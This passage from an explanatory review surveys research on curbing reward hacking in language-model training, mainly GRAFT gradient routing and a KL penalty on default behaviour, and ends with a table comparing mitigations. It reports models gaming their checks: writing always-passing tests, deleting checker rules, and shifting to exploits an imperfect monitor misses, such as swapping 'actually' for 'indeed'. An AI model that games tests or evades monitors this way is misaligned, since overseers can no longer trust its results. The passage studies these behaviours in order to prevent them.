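The team tested GRAFT on an 8-billion-parameter model that had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equaled a target value. The model also returned the test that checked its expression, so it could cheat by writing a test that always passed, removing the rule against using a number twice, or switching to an easier problem. The monitor caught every always-passing test and nothing else.

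With a penalty, the model stopped writing tests that always passed, but it removed the rule in about 26% of attempts. Someone relying on the monitor would have seen no cheating. With GRAFT, the model wrote always-passing tests in up to 38% of attempts during training. When the researchers deleted the forget set, every kind of cheating fell to nearly zero. The model's solve rate on a version with no way to cheat was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

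Ward and colleagues suggest that the other kinds of cheating did not spread because a model that already gets full reward from one exploit gains little by finding another. The penalty removes that easy exploit, which makes searching for others worthwhile. This explanation does not cover all their results. In some smaller experiments, the model kept using exploits that the monitor missed throughout training, yet deleting the forget set still reduced them.

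Those smaller experiments used a 135-million-parameter model in six simple environments. In one, the model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and earned extra reward for words like "actually" or "indeed". The monitor detected "actually" but missed "indeed". With a penalty, the model learned to use "indeed" consistently, while GRAFT suppressed both kinds of word.

GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than a penalty did. If the model cheats in every attempt, it has no honest successes to learn from. Some useful skills may also end up in the forget set and be lost. The separate practice takes extra attempts. Without it, performance fell almost to zero in two of the six simple environments, though it made no significant difference for the 8-billion-parameter model.

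The team also tried GRAFT when training a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate recorded attempts by stronger models. Half of those attempts involved cheating. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the trained model never did. Without that prompt, GRAFT's advantage was unclear. The team ran each method only once, and Hu and colleagues describe the work as limited to small models and simple monitors.

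*Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes a related experiment that replaced the monitor with an internal pattern calculated from 20 pairs of honest and cheating solutions. It found that the pattern was not precise enough to separate the updates reliably.

### Preserving the default behaviour

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a remedy that needs no monitor. They train the model under one system prompt, an instruction that comes before the user's request, while applying a KL penalty to its answers *without* that prompt to keep its default behaviour close to what it was before training. Unlike an ordinary KL penalty, this one restricts the answers being trained only indirectly.

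They tested the method on Qwen3-4B with the same run_tests() loophole. The table averages their results over four system prompts, including one that forbade cheating.

| Training method | Problems solved | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| GRPO | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| GRPO with inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 37.6% |
| GRPO with the penalty on default behaviour | 44.2% | less than 0.1% |

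Both penalties prevented cheating, but the ordinary KL penalty also prevented most of the improvement, while the new one kept it. The new penalty requires generating and scoring extra answers without the system prompt. The differences in accuracy are small and results varied between runs, so the table does not show that the new method solves more problems than plain GRPO.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that preserving the default behaviour makes the model less likely to try the exploit, so reinforcement learning has little to reinforce. When they instead trained the model to imitate cheating solutions, it learned to cheat despite the penalty. It cheated in 74% of answers under the training prompt, but the rate under other prompts fell from about 70% to 11%. The method may therefore work best on exploits that the model rarely tries at first. If a model already cheats by default, the penalty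 would help preserve that behaviour.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Effect on attempts needed | Effect on reward hacking | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | Can reduce them, but not with the usual policy gradient for text | Adds no exploit and removes none | Proof |
| Step scores | Fewer for the policy, but labelling takes many | Can reward padding and steps that the scorer overrates | Mixed, and DeepSeek gave up on them |
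| Written criteria | Fewer, through partial credit | Adds the judge's errors and gaps in the criteria | Known judge biases, otherwise argument |
| Reusing old answers | About a third as many in one comparison | Adds no proxy, but can repeat an exploit | Good for accuracy at 4 and 14 billion parameters, argument for reward hacking |
| On-policy distillation | Fewer for the student, once a teacher exists | Can pass on the teacher's cheating | Argument and related results from imitation |
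| Tasks near a 50% pass rate | Fewer | Can favour broken tasks once cheating spreads | Clear arithmetic, argument for reward hacking |
| Repairing environments | Fewer wasted attempts | From 79% to about 0% for one loophole | Strong for known flaws, tested at 4 billion parameters |
| Early stopping | Saves attempts but gives up later learning | Helps only if developers stop in time | Good for learned reward models, weak for code |
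| Penalties | No saving, and false alarms slow learning | About 0% with a perfect monitor, but undetected cheating can grow | Moderate, from three studies at 4 to 8 billion parameters |
| Screening | Wastes every flagged answer | 0.9% with a perfect monitor, and less reliable than penalties with weak ones | One study at 4 billion parameters |
| Inoculation prompting | No saving, and often less learning | Partial and variable | Moderate, from several studies at 4 to 8 billion parameters |
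| GRAFT | Extra practice attempts | Nearly 0% in the main test | Promising, but from one team and mostly small models |
| Penalty on default behaviour | Extra answers for the penalty | From 50% to less than 0.1% | One experiment at 4 billion parameters |
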